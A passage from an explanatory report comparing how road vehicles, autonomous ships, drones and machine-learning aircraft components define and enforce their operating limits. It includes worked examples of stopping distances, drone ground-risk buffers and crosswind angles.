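- different days or hours of service

Each application requires an updated description of the safety case and more test miles, typically 25,000 for a light vehicle. This rule would apply to the university's plan to run the shuttle after dark.

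The list does not include software updates, though, even if the company has retrained the entire driving model. It also omits a speed increase of exactly 15 mph, which would take the shuttle from 25 km/h to about 49 km/h. At that speed it would need about 53 metres to stop on a wet road, almost three times the 18 metres at which its sensors must detect a child. The manufacturer would still have a duty to deploy a safe vehicle, but this list would not require it to tell the DMV about the change beforehand.

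The DMV can also shrink the ODD after launch by restricting the area, road type, weather or hours of service, or by cutting the size of the fleet. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can do so immediately. To have the restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem.

Emergency services can now also change where a driverless fleet operates. Since July 2026, a manufacturer has had to certify that it will direct its driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an electronic message from an emergency official. This would help with a closed street or a fire, but a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that is already close still has to recognise the danger by itself.

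### US federal practice

At the federal level, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet national safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect. No federal agency has to approve a safety case before launch, and there is no general legal requirement that vehicles stay within their ODD. So when Waymo's cars entered floods and construction zones, the federal response took the form of recalls.

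This could change. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought views on the draft global regulation, which requires a valid safety case. Countries that belong to the 1998 treaty are expected to start incorporating some or all of an adopted regulation, or to explain in writing why they can't. In October, NHTSA (2026) gave the UN working group a paper listing potential chapters, including the safety case, work zones and remote assistance. But federal policy has moved towards lighter regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes an effort to identify "vestigial" safety standards that may no longer serve a purpose, and NHTSA has proposed to streamline its rules for reporting incidents involving automated vehicles.

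The table compares the position in the five systems in December 2026.

| System | Who submits the argument | Who reviews it before launch | Is the ODD a legal limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Approval relates to the declared ODD, and national law governs use |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, in force | Manufacturer | National approval authority or its testing organisation | Approval relates to the declared ODD, and member states govern use |
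| UK Act, not yet fully in effect | Manufacturer at type approval, with details of authorisation still open | Approval authority, then the Secretary of State | Yes, through the limits of the authorisation |
| California permit, in force | Manufacturer, as a description | DMV | Yes, through the permit |
| US federal law | Nobody, as a general rule | Nobody, as a general rule | No, but NHTSA can act on defects |

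### Ships and the operational envelope

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses the concept of an operational envelope in its code for autonomous ships. The envelope combines the conditions in which a ship may operate with the way people and machines divide the work in those conditions. Weather limits alone do not show whether a voyage is safe, because the crew may be on the bridge, asleep below deck or in an office ashore. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one that takes effect in 2032.

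An envelope for a small ferry might include these entries, with illustrative figures.

| Conditions | Who navigates | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open water, visibility above 3 nautical miles | The system | An operator ashore responds to an alarm within 5 minutes |
| Open water, visibility of 1 to 3 nautical miles | The system | The operator watches the console throughout |
| Visibility below 1 nautical mile | The crew | An officer steers from the bridge |
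| Contact with the shore lost | The system | The ferry holds its position until the crew take over |

This envelope includes thick fog only when an officer is on the bridge. An ODD that gave only a minimum visibility could not express that condition. The envelope also makes it less likely that the designers will assume a person is watching while the crew assume the machine is.

The two halves of the envelope depend on each other because vessels keep moving during the time the operator has to respond. At 12 knots, the ferry covers one nautical mile in five minutes. If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap closes by two miles in that time. If the ferry needs another half mile to turn clear, it must detect the other ship at least 2.5 miles away, so the 3-mile limit leaves some margin. But if a speedboat approached at 30 knots, the gap would close by 3.5 miles in five minutes.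 The designers would have to make the system avoid speedboats without the operator's help, or require the operator to stay at the console.

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, is responsible for approving it, often with help from a classification society that inspects ships. The IMO code requires a human master to be in charge of every autonomous ship, although the master need not be on board. To prove the envelope works, the owner needs evidence about people as well as sensors. For example, the owner could sound unannounced alarms at night and record how long the operator takes to understand the traffic and give a safe order.

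### Drones and the SORA method

Drone regulators first consider where the drone will fly. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification of an airliner. In Europe, the drone's operator carries out the assessment and submits it to the national aviation authority, which can authorise the flights.

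The operator first defines the flight geography, the planned flight volume. The contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that strays into it must turn back, stop or land under control. These two volumes make up the operational volume. The ground-risk buffer is the area of ground beyond the operational volume where the drone might come down if it leaves that volume. The operator has to consider the people in the buffer as well as those under the planned route.

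Suppose a drone with four rotors flies at 10 metres per second. Its position may be wrong by 5 metres, it takes 1 second to react after crossing the edge of the flight geography, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The contingency volume must extend at least

5 + 10 × 1 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 25 metres

beyond the planned volume. If the drone crosses this second boundary as well, a safety device cuts the motors after a delay of t seconds. A drone at height h then takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and keeps moving forward at speed v. Ignoring wind and air resistance,

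buffer = v × (t + √(2h/g))

At 10 metres per second, with a 2-second delay and a 3.5-second fall from 60 metres, the buffer is 10 × (2 + 3.5) = 55 metres. Higher speeds increase the distance travelled during both the delay and the fall.

| Speed | Contingency volume | Ground-risk buffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 55 m | 80 m |
| 15 m/s | 42.5 m | 82.5 m | 125 m |
| 20 m/s | 65 m | 110 m | 175 m |

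A simpler starting point in SORA is the one-to-one rule, which makes the buffer at least as wide as the drone's height. Here that means 60 metres, which is enough at 10 metres per second but too little at 15. Air resistance would shorten the horizontal distance the drone travels as it falls, while a tailwind could lengthen it. A fixed-wing aircraft might glide much further, so its operator needs a different calculation.

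The buffer also assumes that the motors stop. A drone that flies on at 10 metres per second would cross all 55 metres in under six seconds. SORA therefore requires evidence of containment, which means that the drone will stay where the assessment assumes it will. In the 2019 edition, the stricter containment level limits the chance of leaving the operational volume to less than one in 10,000 per flight hour and requires that no single failure can take the drone beyond the buffer.

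Testing alone would take 30,000 hours without an exit to support that first figure with 95 per cent confidence, so engineers also need to analyse possible failures. A separate device that can cut the motors even if the main computer has crashed makes the argument much easier, provided the two don't share a battery or a satellite receiver. Under SORA, operators also need to set measurable weather limits and keep to them, because a strong gust can push a drone across any boundary.

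### Learned components in aircraft

In its machine learning guidance, EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls the operating conditions for a whole system the "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for those of the learned component. It separates the two because their limits may be expressed in different terms. The applicant has to define the component's operating parameters, with their ranges and distributions, and trace them to any corresponding parameters in the system's operational domain.

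Consider a system that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Its operational domain might allow crosswinds of up to 25 knots. The network does not measure wind, but the wind affects what it sees, because the pilot points the nose partly into the wind to stay on course. At an approach speed of 140 knots, the angle is

arcsin(25/140) ≈ 10 degrees

The network's own domain must therefore include images in which the runway appears about 10 degrees to either side. If its training images stop at 5 degrees, any crosswind above about 12 knots takes the network outside its domain while the aircraft is still within its limits. The network's domain may also need to cover conditions that pilots wouldn't list among an aircraft's limits, such as image contrast or dirt on the lens.

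EASA requires data to be complete and representative for the component's own domain. The agency sets no universal percentage, so the applicant has to justify the amount of data in each region of it. For the runway detector, complete data includes images with strong crosswinds from both sides, even though most landings have little crosswind, and representative data includes a realistic share of ordinary landings.

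In the guidance, EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs remain within the component's domain and to inform the crew when they don't. EASA wrote the guidance for systems that assist people or work with them, so a pilot can often provide the fallback. The campus shuttle's developers could separate system and component in the same way, but they would need to provide their own fallback in place of the pilot.

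### How the sectors compare

The differences between the sectors concern the kind of limit, who enforces it during operation and what evidence shows that the enforcement works.

| Sector | Kind of limit | Who or what enforces it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Mapped areas plus conditions such as weather | The vehicle and its operator, with regulators able to intervene | Tests of boundary recognition and fallback, and records from service |
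| Ships | Conditions tied to human tasks | The system, the master and the operators | Sea trials and measured human response times |
| Drones | Mainly spatial, with weather limits | The operator, the flight controls and a device that can end the flight | Distance calculations, failure analysis and tests of containment |
| Learned components in aircraft | Conditions at system and component level | A monitor and the crew | Data coverage and tests of the monitor |

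Spatial limits are easier to enforce because the boundary is sharp and fixed, and a satellite receiver can usually measure the distance to it. A drone can also carry a second, independent receiver. A car often relies on the same cameras and lidar both to drive and to recognise heavy rain or a closed lane. If those sensors fail, the car may no longer detect the road or the condition that should make it stop.

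Road developers can still use the idea of a contingency volume. The shuttle's rain threshold of 3.4 mm/h already works this way, though it doesn't help in a sudden downpour. A ship that loses its link to shore also has no margin, so it needs a response that works without warning.

California's rules require a description of what a vehicle does outside its ODD, but they don't set a maximum rate for undetected exits, as SORA's stricter level does for drones that leave their operational volume. A numerical limit would be easier to enforce than a description, though developers would struggle to show that they met it. If the limit were one missed exit in 1,000, the shuttle would have to detect about 3,000 exits in a row, as Waymo would with lane closures. At 20 cloudbursts a year, that would take 150 years, so most of the evidence would have to come from sprinklers, recorded weather and tests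 of the sensors.
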